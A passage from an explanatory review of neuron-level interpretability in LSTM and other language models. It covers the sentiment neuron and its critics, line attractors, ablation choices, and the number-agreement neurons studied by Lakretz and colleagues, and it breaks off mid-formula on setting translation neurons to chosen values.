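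Antverg and Belinkov also tested the rankings by changing the top-ranked neurons and observing which words the model predicted. The ranking made without a probe did best in most cases, although it usually did worse than the other two in the probing tests. The best neurons for decoding a concept are therefore not necessarily the ones that most affect the model's predictions.

### The count depends on the coordinate system

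Counting neurons assumes that single neurons are a natural unit. Suppose a state has two neurons, where the first holds the concept z and the second holds an unrelated fact u, each equal to 1 or −1. Rotating the state by 45 degrees gives the new neurons (z + u)/√2 and (u − z)/√2.

| Original neurons (z, u) | Rotated neurons |
|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1.41, 0 |
| 1, −1 | 0, −1.41 |
| −1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |
| −1, −1 | −1.41, 0 |

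Before the rotation, a probe of neuron 1 always predicts z correctly. Afterwards, a threshold on either neuron alone predicts z correctly at most 75% of the time, because a value of 0 occurs with both values of z. A linear probe of both neurons, with weights of 0.71 and −0.71, is still always correct. The rotation therefore raises the number of neurons needed from one to two without changing the information in the pair.

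If later layers read the state only through a weight matrix, training should not strongly favor the original state over a rotated one, since a matching change in the weights would cancel the rotation. An LSTM is different because its gates act on each neuron separately. In the update cₜ = f ∘ cₜ₋₁ + i ∘ g, each coordinate of the old cell state has its own forget gate.

Suppose the network needs to keep z and erase u. In the original coordinates, forget gates of 1 and 0 do this. In the rotated coordinates, the state (0, −1.41), which stands for z = 1 and u = −1, would have to become (0.71, −0.71). No forget gate can turn 0 into 0.71. The LSTM could still add the missing value through its input gate, but it would have to recompute information it could otherwise have kept. This creates pressure during training to store facts in separate neurons if the network needs to forget them at different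 times.

The argument does not imply that every concept has its own neuron. If the network always keeps and erases two facts together, their neurons can have equal forget gates, which work just as well if a rotation mixes the two facts across those neurons. The squashing function tanh also acts on each neuron separately, but it is nearly linear for small values and so favors particular axes only weakly. The numbering of the neurons is arbitrary, so the finding that one neuron, number 109, predicts length with an R² of 0.894 does not depend on it.

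Other designs give less reason to count neurons. Each of ELMo's LSTMs has 4,096 cells per layer but outputs only 512 weighted sums of them, and Durrani and colleagues counted these sums as neurons. The gates do not act on the sums directly, so the argument for counting neurons is weaker for the 368 they reported for parts of speech. In Mamba-2, a single factor αₜ shrinks the whole state at each update, so rotating the state leaves the update intact if one also rotates the vectors the model uses to write to the state and read from it.

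Gurnee and colleagues make a similar distinction within transformers. They probe the neurons inside the feed-forward layers, where a non-linear function acts on each neuron separately. They see no comparable reason for concepts to line up with single coordinates of the vector that passes from layer to layer. BERT's layer outputs are largely vectors of this kind, so the count of 35 dimensions that Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found there depends more on the choice of axes than a count of LSTM cells does.

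### Concepts that one neuron can't separate

Even with well-chosen axes, some concepts need several neurons because of their shape. Suppose a neuron encodes the exact length of a sentence and the concept is "between 10 and 20 words". A single threshold on that neuron can separate short sentences from long ones, but it can't separate sentences of 10 to 20 words from both shorter and longer ones. Two neurons would be enough if one were active above 9 words and the other below 21, since both would be active only in that range.

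Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) give general conditions for separating a concept with one or several neurons in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. They study sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to rewrite a model's internal vectors as longer ones with few non-zero entries. Each entry acts as a neuron that is active when a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. One such neuron can separate a concept only if the convex hull of the concept's examples (the smallest region without dents that contains them) does not touch the convex hull of all other examples. Several neurons that must all be active together can separate the concept if no other examples lie inside its convex hull or on the edge. The sentences of 10 to 20 words meet only the second condition.

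Even when the conditions allow suitable neurons to exist, training may not produce them. In one experiment with artificial data, a concept lay in the middle of the others, so no single neuron could separate it. The best neuron had an F1 score of 0.405, and seven neurons together reached 0.887. Another concept lay at the edge, so one neuron could separate it perfectly, and in some autoencoders one did. In another autoencoder, the best single neuron scored only 0.475, and three were needed to reach 0.996. A concept may therefore need several neurons either because of its geometry or because of the particular neurons that training produced.

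The same ambiguity affects probes of an LSTM, although these results are about sparse autoencoders and a k-neuron probe takes a weighted sum of the neurons' values instead of requiring every neuron to be active. If a one-neuron probe scores poorly and a three-neuron probe scores well, the LSTM may encode the concept across three neurons that also carry other information, or the researcher's concept may be a combination of simpler ones. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of "living female soccer player", which a model could represent with one neuron each for being alive, being female and playing soccer.

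When a concept is a union of simpler ones, the pattern of activity can show whether neurons encode it jointly or each encode a simpler concept. Gurnee and colleagues found separate neurons for different kinds of athletes, and usually only one of them was active for any given athlete. If the neurons encoded "athlete" jointly, they would be active together. This test does not help with a concept that requires several simpler ones at once, such as "soccer player", because all three neurons are active whether they encode it jointly or separately. Researchers have to probe for the simpler concepts separately.

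The size of the network also affects how many neurons a probe needs. Gurnee and colleagues compared transformers with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. On average, larger models needed fewer neurons per concept, and some concepts had a dedicated neuron only in the larger models. But a larger model may also make finer distinctions, with separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in computer code and shouting, where a small model has a single neuron for words in capital letters. A probe for "capital letters" would then need more neurons in the larger model.

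## The sentiment neuron: one finding, its replications and its critics

The best-known single neuron in a recurrent network tracks whether a product review is favourable. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever found it at OpenAI and reported it in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017). Others have since retested the released network or trained new ones. The measurements mostly agree, but researchers disagree about what it means for one neuron to contain a concept.

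### How a probe exposed one neuron

Radford and colleagues trained a language model to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon reviews, about 38 billion bytes of text. The model was a multiplicative LSTM with a single layer of 4,096 neurons. In this LSTM variant, the current input rescales the previous hidden state before it reaches the gates. Training took a month and used no sentiment labels.

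The researchers then ran the frozen network over labelled sentences and trained a logistic regression with an L1 penalty on the final cell states. This probe was 91.8% accurate on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), which contains sentences from film reviews, compared with 90.2% for the best earlier system. According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the probe needed 232 labelled examples to match that earlier system, which had used 6,920.

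The L1 probe used few neurons, and one of them had a far larger weight than the rest. On the longer film reviews of the IMDB dataset, this neuron's final values fell into two well-separated groups, one for favourable and one for unfavourable reviews. A threshold on this neuron alone classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a probe of all 4,096 neurons. Radford and colleagues concluded that this neuron's value holds almost all the sentiment information the network retains.

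The neuron's value changes as the network reads, shifting sharply after words such as "best" and "horrendous" and at the ends of sentences. In "And about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film", the value moves in the negative direction after "lost" and further at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" expresses no opinion.

The team tested whether the neuron affects the output by fixing its hidden value at 1 or −1 at every step while the network wrote new reviews. The network produced praise for a hammock and a pair of trousers when the value was 1, and mostly complaints when it was −1. This is weak evidence that the network uses the neuron, because the team published only a handful of samples for each setting, with no count of how many matched the intended sentiment and no comparison with other neurons. They acknowledge in a later version of *Learning to Generate Reviews and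 Discovering Sentiment* that the negative samples sometimes contain positive sentences, perhaps because the training data has over five times as many five-star as one-star reviews. The intervention is also extreme, because hidden values in normal operation always lie strictly between −1 and 1 and never reach either setting.

Chada (2017), in *Sentiment Neuron*, tested the released network on Yelp reviews. Classifying a review as favourable whenever the neuron's value was positive was 93.67% accurate, compared with 94.86% for a probe of all the neurons. Chada describes the single-neuron rule as needing no training, but finding the neuron among 4,096 and learning which sign meant "favourable" required labels, even if a few would have been enough.

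Chada also fixed another neuron, number 801, at −1, and the network wrote "This is the greatest movie ever!" One favourable sample means little when most of the training reviews are favourable, but it shows why the original experiment needed other neurons as a control.

### Does the neuron appear in other networks?

Radford and colleagues trained a second network that differed only in how they parameterised the weights. Its best neuron scored 92.42% on IMDB, so the first neuron was not an accident of one training run. Puri, Kirby and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Language Modeling*, cut the training time for a network of this size from a month to four hours with 128 GPUs.

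In some retrained networks the neuron has the opposite sign, with negative values for favourable reviews. This difference is unimportant because the sign can be reversed without changing the network's output. Changing the sign of the weights that produce a neuron's candidate value also changes the sign of its cell and hidden values, and changing the sign of every weight applied to the neuron's output then restores exactly the same network output. Training therefore favours neither sign.

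Carvalho, whose part-of-speech probes appeared earlier, first tried to replicate the sentiment result with an ordinary LSTM of 2,048 neurons. Training stopped after 22 days and about 65 million reviews. On SST, a probe of all the neurons scored 84.8%, and neuron 981 alone scored 80%. Neuron 981 misclassified "Sometimes, nothing satisfies like old-fashioned swashbuckling" as negative, for example. A sentiment neuron can therefore develop without the original network's multiplicative design and with half as many neurons.

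In *Finding Semantic Units in Deep Language Models*, a bachelor's thesis at the same university, Denk (2018) tested how much text a network needs to develop a sentiment neuron by training LSTMs on 0.2, 2 and 20 million Amazon reviews. No sentiment neuron developed with 0.2 million. Results improved with more reviews and more neurons, up to about 87% on SST for a probe of the whole state. Each network went through its reviews only once, so networks with fewer reviews also had fewer weight updates. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of more varied text from that of longer training.

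Denk also looked for single neurons for two other concepts. In preliminary runs with 1,024 neurons, the best neuron for spam classified 87% of emails correctly, compared with 91% for all neurons. For happy and sad song lyrics, the figures were 61% and 62%. Even all the neurons together contained little information about mood, so the one-point gap does not show that the network concentrates mood in one neuron. Denk concluded that no mood neuron had developed.

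The result was different for sentiment in music. *Learning to Generate Music With Sentiment* (2021) trained a multiplicative LSTM of the same size to generate music, and an L1 probe for sentiment kept 161 of its 4,096 neurons. The researchers inferred that changing one neuron would not control the sentiment, so they used a genetic algorithm to adjust the weights of all 161. They still could not make the network generate consistently negative pieces. The number of neurons kept depends on the strength of the L1 penalty, so it is only a rough guide to how widely the network spreads the concept.

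### Removing the neuron from the probe

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, asked how much sentiment information remains outside the sentiment neuron. Using OpenAI's released weights, they trained three probes: one on all the neurons, one on all except the sentiment neuron, and one on the sentiment neuron alone. Besides SST and IMDB, they used short film reviews (MR) and customer reviews (CR). The table gives accuracies in per cent.

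| Neurons in the probe | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| The sentiment neuron alone | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Leaving out the neuron lowers accuracy by at most 0.66 points. Using it alone lowers accuracy by 0.8 points on IMDB but by 3 or more on each of the other three datasets. On SST, that means 39% more errors. Radford and colleagues had published a single-neuron score only for IMDB, the most favourable of the four.

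Donnelly and Roegiest also suggest that the neuron may hinder the probe, because accuracy on SST rises by 0.11 points without it. They tested on a fifth of the dataset's 9,613 sentences, so the probe classified only about two more sentences correctly. They then left out each of the 4,096 neurons in turn, retraining the probe each time. The best result was 92.15%, or about seven more correct sentences than with all neurons. With so many attempts, a gain of that size could easily be luck. Leaving out several of the apparently harmful neurons together brought no substantial improvement, which also suggests chance.

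Their comparison with random sets is more convincing. They drew 1,000 random sets of 100 neurons and trained a probe on each. Most of these probes beat the sentiment neuron on SST, and the neuron's score fell in the lower tail of the distribution. A random set of 100 has only a 2.4% chance of including the sentiment neuron, so its presence in some of the sets can't explain this result.

A probe on 100 neurons has 100 weights to fit, while a probe on the sentiment neuron has only one, so the sentiment neuron is still exceptional if it takes about 100 randomly chosen neurons to match it. The random sets do show that sentiment can be decoded from many parts of the state. Without the same test on an untrained network, we can't tell exactly how much of this comes from training, but traces of individual words are unlikely to explain all of it, because a classifier that only counts words scores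 about 80% on SST, well below most of the random sets.

### One word at the end

Donnelly and Roegiest next added the word "Wonderful" or "Terrible" to the end of every test example, without retraining the probes. They compared two probes that read all 4,096 neurons, one using the final cell state and the other using the cell state averaged over the whole text.

| Dataset and probe | Nothing added | "Wonderful" added | "Terrible" added |
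|---|---|---|---|
| SST, final state | 91.76 | 52.17 | 72.16 |
| SST, average state | 88.03 | 89.13 | 89.02 |
| IMDB, final state, one word | 92.28 | 91.16 | 90.69 |
| IMDB, final state, ten words | 92.28 | 50.30 | 53.17 |
| IMDB, average state, ten words | 92.82 | 89.73 | 92.68 |

One word at the end of a sentence can bring the final-state probe's accuracy close to chance without making its predictions random. If "Wonderful" makes the probe classify almost every sentence as favourable, its accuracy falls to the share of sentences that are favourable, which is about half.

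The test shows that the final state is a fragile summary of a short text, but it reveals little about the sentiment neuron because the probe read every neuron. It also does not show that the network made a mistake. The network's task is to predict the next byte, and a review that has just reached "Wonderful" will probably continue favourably. Radford and colleagues describe the neuron's value as a running estimate of *local* sentiment. Researchers who classify a whole review by the neuron's last value are using that local estimate as a measure of overall sentiment.

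### Sufficient, necessary and exclusive

Much of the disagreement disappears if we separate three properties. A set of neurons is *sufficient* for decoding a concept if a probe that reads only those neurons does about as well as a probe of the whole state. It is *necessary* if a probe retrained on all the other neurons does clearly worse. It is *exclusive* if the other neurons contain almost no usable information about the concept.

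The sentiment neuron alone is nearly sufficient for classifying long reviews, coming within about a point of the whole hidden state on both IMDB and Yelp, but it is less sufficient for single sentences. It is not necessary on any of the four datasets, and it is far from the only neuron that carries sentiment. The original L1 probe could not have revealed these other neurons, since it tends to leave out duplicates.

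Donnelly and Roegiest therefore refute the claim that almost all of the network's sentiment information sits in this neuron, if that means little remains elsewhere. Their own measurement on IMDB closely matches the original, and their findings do not affect the experiment in which Radford and colleagues changed the sentiment of generated text.

Donnelly and Roegiest call their procedure "ablation", but they removed the neuron only from the probe's input. The neuron stayed intact in the running network, so it could still influence all the others at later steps. Suppose neuron 2 copies the value that neuron 1 had one step earlier. A probe without access to neuron 1 would lose little accuracy because it could read neuron 2, but holding neuron 1 at zero in the running network would erase the information from both. The table above is therefore compatible with a network that depends heavily on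 its sentiment neuron and with one that barely uses it, and only ablation inside the network can distinguish the two.

### Storing a running total along a line

A single neuron can predict sentiment well on its own and still be dispensable if many neurons reflect the same underlying quantity. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues found such a quantity in networks trained directly to classify reviews (*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, 2019). They studied LSTMs, GRUs, a simpler gated design and plain recurrent networks on three datasets.

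Their explanation starts from fixed points, which are states that the network leaves unchanged when it receives no input. A network with a continuous line of fixed points can stop anywhere along it and so remember a number. If states near the line also return to it, the line is called a line attractor. A made-up state of two neurons is enough to build one:

aₜ = aₜ₋₁ + eₜ

bₜ = 0.5bₜ₋₁

Let e be 1 for "great", −1 for "awful" and 0 for "the". Every state with b = 0 is a fixed point when e = 0. The value of a is the number of favourable words the network has read minus the number of unfavourable ones. Any disturbance in b halves at each step.

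To find fixed points in a trained network, the team searched for states h that minimise

q = (1/N)‖h − F(h, 0)‖²,

where F is the network's update, 0 stands for an empty input and N is the number of neurons. In each design they found about 500 approximate fixed points. These lay close to a one-dimensional curve that pointed in nearly the same direction as the weights of the output layer.

They then approximated the update near each fixed point by a linear one. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, a share λᵏ of any disturbance remains after k steps. The time constant, τ = 1/|ln |λ||, is the number of steps after which about 37% remains. In the LSTM trained on Yelp, the slowest direction had a time constant of roughly 1,000 words and the next two of roughly 100. By the end of an average Yelp review, about 175 words long, 84% of the first word's effect would remain along the slowest direction,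 but only 17% along a direction with a time constant of 100.

The slowest direction ran along the line of fixed points. Favourable words pushed the state one way along it, unfavourable words pushed it the other way, and neutral words had little effect. The networks solved most of the task by keeping a running total of favourable minus unfavourable words. The linear approximation has an error of about 10% per step. These errors accumulate over a document, and the linearised LSTM classified reviews much worse than the real one.

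A line through a 4,096-dimensional state need not follow any neuron's axis. As the state moves along it, every neuron whose axis is not at right angles to the line changes too, so many neurons give noisy readings of the same total. An example with made-up noise levels shows what a probe would find. Let z be 1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one, equally often. The network's total s is z plus noise with a variance of 0.5, because the network misjudges some reviews. After rescaling, one main neuron holds s plus further noise with a variance of 0.2, and each of the other 4,095 holds s plus noise with a variance of 15. If all the noise is Gaussian and independent, the best linear probes score as follows:

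| Neurons in the probe | Made-up state (%) | Measured on SST (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 92.1 | 91.76 |
| All except the main neuron | 92.1 | 91.87 |
| The main neuron alone | 88.4 | 88.52 |
| 100 of the other neurons | 89.3 | mostly above 88.52 |

Each of the other neurons alone would be right only 60% of the time. Averaging 100 of them removes most of their separate noise, so the average gives a slightly better estimate of s than the main neuron does. No set of neurons can exceed 92.1% accuracy, because they all share the error in s.

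The close match shows only that a single underlying dimension could account for all four results, because the noise levels were chosen to produce that match. Maheswaranathan and colleagues studied networks trained to classify sentiment, whereas the network with the sentiment neuron also has to track spelling, grammar and topic. Whether that network also has a line attractor is an open question.

### Words that change the meaning of other words

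A running total can't handle "not bad" because it treats each word separately. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, found that shuffling the words of Yelp reviews lowered a GRU's accuracy by about 4 points, to near that of a classifier that only counts words, so the GRU must do more than count.

They found that words such as "not" and "extremely" push the state off the line rather than along it. The state returns over the next 5 to 10 words, and until then it changes the effect of each word the network reads. After "not", for example, favourable words move the total less towards favourable, or even towards unfavourable. Two directions accounted for 96.2% of the variance in these displacements. When the researchers removed both directions from the state at every step, the GRU no longer handled such phrases properly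 but still added up favourable and unfavourable words. A probe for overall sentiment would find the line but could easily miss these two directions, although the GRU needs them to get the total right.

The same GRU gives extra weight to the end of a review, because a sentiment word's effect on the output starts large and takes about 50 words to shrink to its lasting value. This may partly explain why one added word could mislead Donnelly and Roegiest's final-state probe, though removing the extra weight by adding 50 blank tokens to every review lowered the GRU's test accuracy by only 0.05 points. On IMDB, where reviews are about ten times as long as in the other datasets, one added word hardly affected the final-state probe, but ten did. We would expect this if the state accumulates evidence, since one word changes a large total less than a small one.

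### From one neuron to one direction

Binary sentiment is an unusually good candidate for a single neuron, because one number is enough to separate favourable from unfavourable. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) describes how the line generalises when a recurrent network sorts text into N categories. The attractors form a simplex with N − 1 dimensions, which is a triangle for three categories and a tetrahedron for four. With three or more categories, a search for one neuron that distinguishes them all would probably fail, even if the network organised them very simply.

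Later researchers studying sentiment in transformers have looked for directions instead of neurons. In *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024) found that one direction captures most of the information about sentiment in a range of models, with positive text at one end and negative text at the other. An earlier version, *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), includes a kind of control that the first sentiment-neuron experiment lacked. Removing the sentiment directions at every word and layer lowered accuracy on a classification task to 62%, while removing random directions changed the results by less than 1%.

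Removing the sentiment direction only at commas reduced the transformer's accuracy by 18%. Commas express no sentiment themselves, so the transformer had apparently gathered information from the preceding words at those positions. The sentiment neuron's large changes at the ends of sentences look similar, but nobody has shown that the LSTM depends on them in the same way.

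## Switching neurons off: what ablation shows about use

Researchers test whether an LSTM needs a neuron, such as the sentiment neuron, by ablating it. They fix the neuron's value while the network runs, usually at every step, so that its normal value reaches neither the output layer nor the next state, and measure how the output changes. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021) describes how researchers have used ablation to find neurons that matter to a network's overall performance and others that matter to one kind of output.

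### Choosing a replacement value and a baseline

An ablated neuron still needs a value. Researchers usually set it to zero, to the neuron's average over a dataset, or to the value the neuron had on another input drawn at random (resampling).

Suppose a neuron always has the value 0.8. It carries no information about the input, but the network's other weights were trained with that constant. Setting it to zero can therefore hurt performance even though no information is lost, while setting it to its average changes nothing. Using the average can cause problems for a neuron that is always either −1 or 1, because the average may be 0, a value the rest of the network has never received from it. Resampling avoids this by replacing the neuron's value with one it took on another input.

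The choice can also change what a neuron appears to do. Suppose singular and plural subjects are equally common, a neuron is −1 after a singular subject and 0 after a plural one, and the network picks a singular verb whenever the neuron is below −0.4.

| Replacement value | Correct verbs after singular subjects (%) | Correct verbs after plural subjects (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Zero | 0 | 100 |
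| Average (−0.5) | 100 | 0 |
| Resampled | 50 | 50 |

Each replacement removes the same information and gives an average accuracy of 50%. But replacing the neuron's value with zero makes the neuron seem to matter only for singular subjects, while replacing it with the average makes it seem to matter only for plural ones.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that replacing neurons' outputs with their averages hurt an image classifier more than setting them to zero. This is probably because the classifier's neurons output zero whenever their input is negative, so zero is a normal value for them. An LSTM's hidden values can be positive or negative, and zero may not be common.

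Ablating several neurons at once nearly always does some damage, so researchers need to compare that damage with the effect of ablating random sets of the same size. *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* (2020) reports this comparison for nine "controller" neurons and ten "integrator" neurons in the second layer of an LSTM. Ablating the controllers lowered the probability of the correct next word more than ablating random neurons did. Ablating the integrators lowered it less than ablating random neurons did, so without the random sets the integrators would have looked important too. At the last word of a sentence, however, ablating the controllers did less damage than ablating random neurons, so an average over all words can hide where a neuron matters.

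*On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) applied the same control to a much larger model, a 32-layer language model with 458,752 neurons. It identified 5,228 of these neurons as important for grammatical categories. Disabling them changed the part of speech of the next predicted word in 41.2% of cases, compared with about 3.6% when the same number of random neurons were disabled in each layer.

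### Two neurons for a distant subject

The most detailed ablation study of an LSTM concerns grammatical number. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019), Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues used the English language model that Giulianelli and colleagues had probed, which was trained only to predict the next word in Wikipedia text. They set each of the LSTM's 1,300 neurons to zero in turn and checked whether the model still preferred the correct verb form. They generated the test sentences from templates, with 600 for each combination of template and grammatical number.

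Two neurons in the second layer, 776 and 988, had an unusually large effect on accuracy when switched off. The table gives accuracies in per cent, and a dash means that accuracy fell by less than 10 points.

| Example | Intact LSTM | Without neuron 776 | Without neuron 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy greets | 100 | – | – |
| the boys greet | 100 | – | – |
| the boy near the car greets | 99.2 | – | – |
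| the boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| the boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| the boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| the boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |
| the boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |

Removing one neuron brings accuracy close to chance in three of the four rows where a noun of the opposite number comes between subject and verb, and lowers it by about 36 points in the fourth. Picking the two most damaging neurons out of 1,300 exaggerates their effect, but only slightly, because the standard error with 600 sentences is about 2 points. The other 1,298 neurons serve as controls, and removing any one of them had no comparable effect.

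Neuron 776 matters for plural subjects and neuron 988 for singular ones, so Lakretz and colleagues call them the plural and the singular unit. As in the made-up example, this division arises partly from replacing each neuron's value with zero. Each neuron is already near zero when the subject has the other grammatical number, so setting it to zero changes little.

On a standard test set of natural sentences, removing neuron 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing 988, the singular neuron, lowered it by less than 10 points. Anyone who tested only on natural text could have missed neuron 988.

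### The gates of a number neuron, word by word

Lakretz and colleagues also recorded the gates of both neurons. The numbers below are made up, but they follow the usual LSTM update and imitate what the team observed in neuron 988 as the LSTM reads "the boy near the cars" and has to predict "greets".

| Word | Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate | Cell value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | – | – | – | 0.30 |
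| boy | 0.0 | 1.0 | −0.9 | −0.90 |
| near | 1.0 | 0.3 | −0.8 | −1.14 |
| the | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | −1.14 |
| cars | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | −1.14 |

The forget gate closes at "boy", erasing the cell's previous value, and the input gate opens, writing a negative value for "singular". The forget gate then stays near 1, which preserves the new value. The input gate is shut by the time the LSTM processes "cars", so the plural noun can't overwrite it. When the subject is plural, the input gate stays shut from the start, the cell remains near zero, and neuron 776 stores the number instead.

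The input gate is still partly open at the word after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns, where the second noun determines the number. The partly open gate also explains how the cell value could fall below −1, as it did in the real network. A single write into an empty cell can't do that, because the input gate is below 1 and the candidate is above −1.

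When the verb is due, the output gate opens and the hidden value becomes tanh(−1.14) = −0.81. The neuron's weights to singular verb forms are negative, and its weights to plural forms are positive. If these weights were −2 and 2, the neuron would add 1.6 to the score of "greets" and subtract 1.6 from the score of "greet", multiplying the odds of "greets" over "greet" by about 26. Setting the hidden value to zero removes this contribution.

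### Ten neurons that follow the last noun

No single ablation harmed agreement when the verb came straight after the subject, so the LSTM must also hold the subject's number elsewhere. To find out where, Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear probe on the state at the subject, leaving out neurons 776 and 988, and tested it at later words, much as Giulianelli and colleagues had done with their matrix of time steps. They used only sentences in which the second noun differed in number from the subject. They scored the probe by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it gives a higher "plural" score to a random sentence with a plural subject than to one with a singular subject. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

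The AUC stayed fairly high until the article before the second noun, then fell to about zero at the noun itself. An AUC of zero means the probe was consistently wrong, because the neurons had switched to the number of "cars". Probes of neuron 776 or 988 alone scored well throughout.

The researchers identified ten of these short-range neurons in the second layer, each with opposite weights to singular and plural verbs. Ablating them lowered accuracy on every easy task significantly more than ablating random sets of ten did (p < 0.01, 1,000 random sets). Either these neurons or the system that includes neuron 988 is enough to get the verb right in "the boy greets", so removing neuron 988 doesn't cause an error there.

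Probing and ablation lead to different conclusions about whether the two long-range neurons are necessary. Near the subject, a probe can decode the subject's number well without them. But once another noun intervenes, the LSTM depends on them, because the remaining neurons no longer hold the right number.

The two systems may also explain why Giulianelli and colleagues found that, on sentences this LSTM got wrong, probe accuracy dropped below chance after the intervening noun. Lakretz and colleagues noticed, without a systematic count, that the long-range neurons almost always encoded the correct number even when the LSTM chose the wrong verb. If so, the state held both the correct and the wrong number, and a probe of the whole layer may have relied mainly on the more numerous short-range neurons.

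### A neuron that controls the gates

A number neuron has to open its gates at the subject of the sentence and keep later nouns out, so something must signal where the subject's phrase begins and ends. Lakretz and colleagues searched for this signal with a probe. They labelled each word with its depth, the number of phrases still open at that point in the parse tree. In "ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", the labels are 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 2, 3, 4. Depth tends to increase along a sentence, so a probe could score well by decoding only position. They therefore sampled 4,033 words so that every combination of depth (3 to 8) and position (7th to 12th word) was equally common. A ridge regression on the hidden states predicted depth with an R² of 0.85.

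A few neurons had weights more than three standard deviations from the mean. Ablating them together lowered accuracy on sentences with an intervening noun, compared with ablating 1,000 random sets of the same size. The five tests gave p-values of <0.001, 0.011, 0.024, 0.034 and 0.052. Only the first meets the 0.01 threshold that a strict correction for five tests would require, so this evidence is weaker than that for the number neurons.

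The value of one neuron in the group, 1150, rose from the subject to the verb and dropped right afterwards, even when a relative clause with its own verb came in between. To see whether neuron 1150 could control the number neurons, 776 and 988, Lakretz and colleagues examined the weights from it to the number neurons' gates. They scaled each weight by how active its sending neuron gets, then compared it with the other weights into the same gate. The weights to the forget gates of 776 and 988 were 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the mean, and those to the input gates were 16.2 and 7.2 below it.

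Suppose neuron 1150 has a value of 0.8 and made-up weights of 5 to the forget gate and −5 to the input gate. It would add 4 to the sum entering the forget gate and subtract 4 from the sum entering the input gate. If nothing else contributed, the gates would be σ(4) = 0.98 and σ(−4) = 0.02, so the cell would keep 91% of its value over five words and take in almost nothing new. When neuron 1150 turns negative after the verb, the same weights close the forget gate and open the input gate, so the cell can take in the next subject.

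The three methods support one another. The regression led to neuron 1150 but couldn't show that any other neuron responds to it. The weights show that it pushes the right gates in the right directions, and the ablations show that agreement across a noun depends on the neurons those gates control. The role of neuron 1150 is the least certain part. The team ablated 1,300 neurons one at a time, including 1150, and only ablating 776 or 988 consistently brought accuracy to chance. Other neurons can probably keep the gates set correctly without 1150.

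### Twenty Italian networks

Lakretz and colleagues confirmed their main findings in English models with other random starting weights and settings. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues then repeated the search in Italian (*Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, 2020), using one released LSTM and 19 of their own that differed only in their starting weights. They ranked the neurons by how much damage ablating each one alone caused, then ablated the top one, the top two and so on up to the top ten.

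For plural subjects with a singular noun in between, removing fewer than four neurons reduced accuracy to chance in every network, and the average was two. Removing more pushed accuracy below chance, because the damaged networks chose the singular in most cases, as if it were the default. Accuracy near 50% after ablation can therefore reflect a partial shift toward a consistent error rather than random guessing, and the result for plural subjects is hard to interpret without the one for singular subjects.

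Nineteen of the 20 networks had a long-range number neuron whose gates behaved as they did in English. In seven of them, a single neuron encoded singular and plural with opposite signs. The networks also had neurons for grammatical gender, which Italian adjectives must match. Ablating three of these brought accuracy on adjectives to between 52% and 56% when a noun of the other gender intervened, and the networks did not default to either gender.

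The discovery that so few neurons carry number over a distance also led to a prediction that the LSTM should fail when it has to carry two numbers at once. In "the boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters", the long-range neurons are still holding the number of "boy" when "farmer" arrives. The short-range neurons can't supply the number for "watches", because by then they have switched to the number of "fathers". The Italian model scored below chance on such inner verbs, while Italian speakers made more errors there but stayed above chance. Because the test didn't change the network, an abnormal replacement value can't explain the model's failure.

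### Setting a neuron to a chosen value

Besides removing information by ablation, researchers can put new information in. In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) did both in LSTM translation networks with 500 neurons per layer. They trained 18 networks, three for each of five target languages and three that reproduced the English input.

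They first ranked the neurons without any labels, assuming that separately trained networks develop similar neurons for whatever matters to the task. One ranking scored each neuron by its highest correlation with any neuron in another network, as Dalvi and colleagues also did. Another found the neuron's best match in each of the other networks and used the lowest of these correlations, which favours neurons that have a close match in every network. A third scored the neuron by how well a linear regression on all of another network's neurons could predict it, which also detects information that is spread across many neurons in the other network.

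In an English–Spanish network, zeroing the top 50 neurons of any of these rankings lowered the BLEU score, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations, by 15 to 20 points. Zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by 2 to 3 points. The encoder processed the whole sentence normally, and the team zeroed the neurons only in the states passed to the decoder. The experiment therefore measures how much the decoder depends on these neurons, but does not measure their influence on later encoder states.

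Many of the top neurons tracked word position, which accounted for 92% of the variance in neuron 464 and 88% in neuron 342. The identity of the current word accounted for 94% of the variance in neuron 260.

To control a translation, Bau and colleagues looked for neurons that predicted a property of the translated word, such as its tense. They then set those neurons, at the source word, to

α = μ₁ + β(μ₁ − μ₂).

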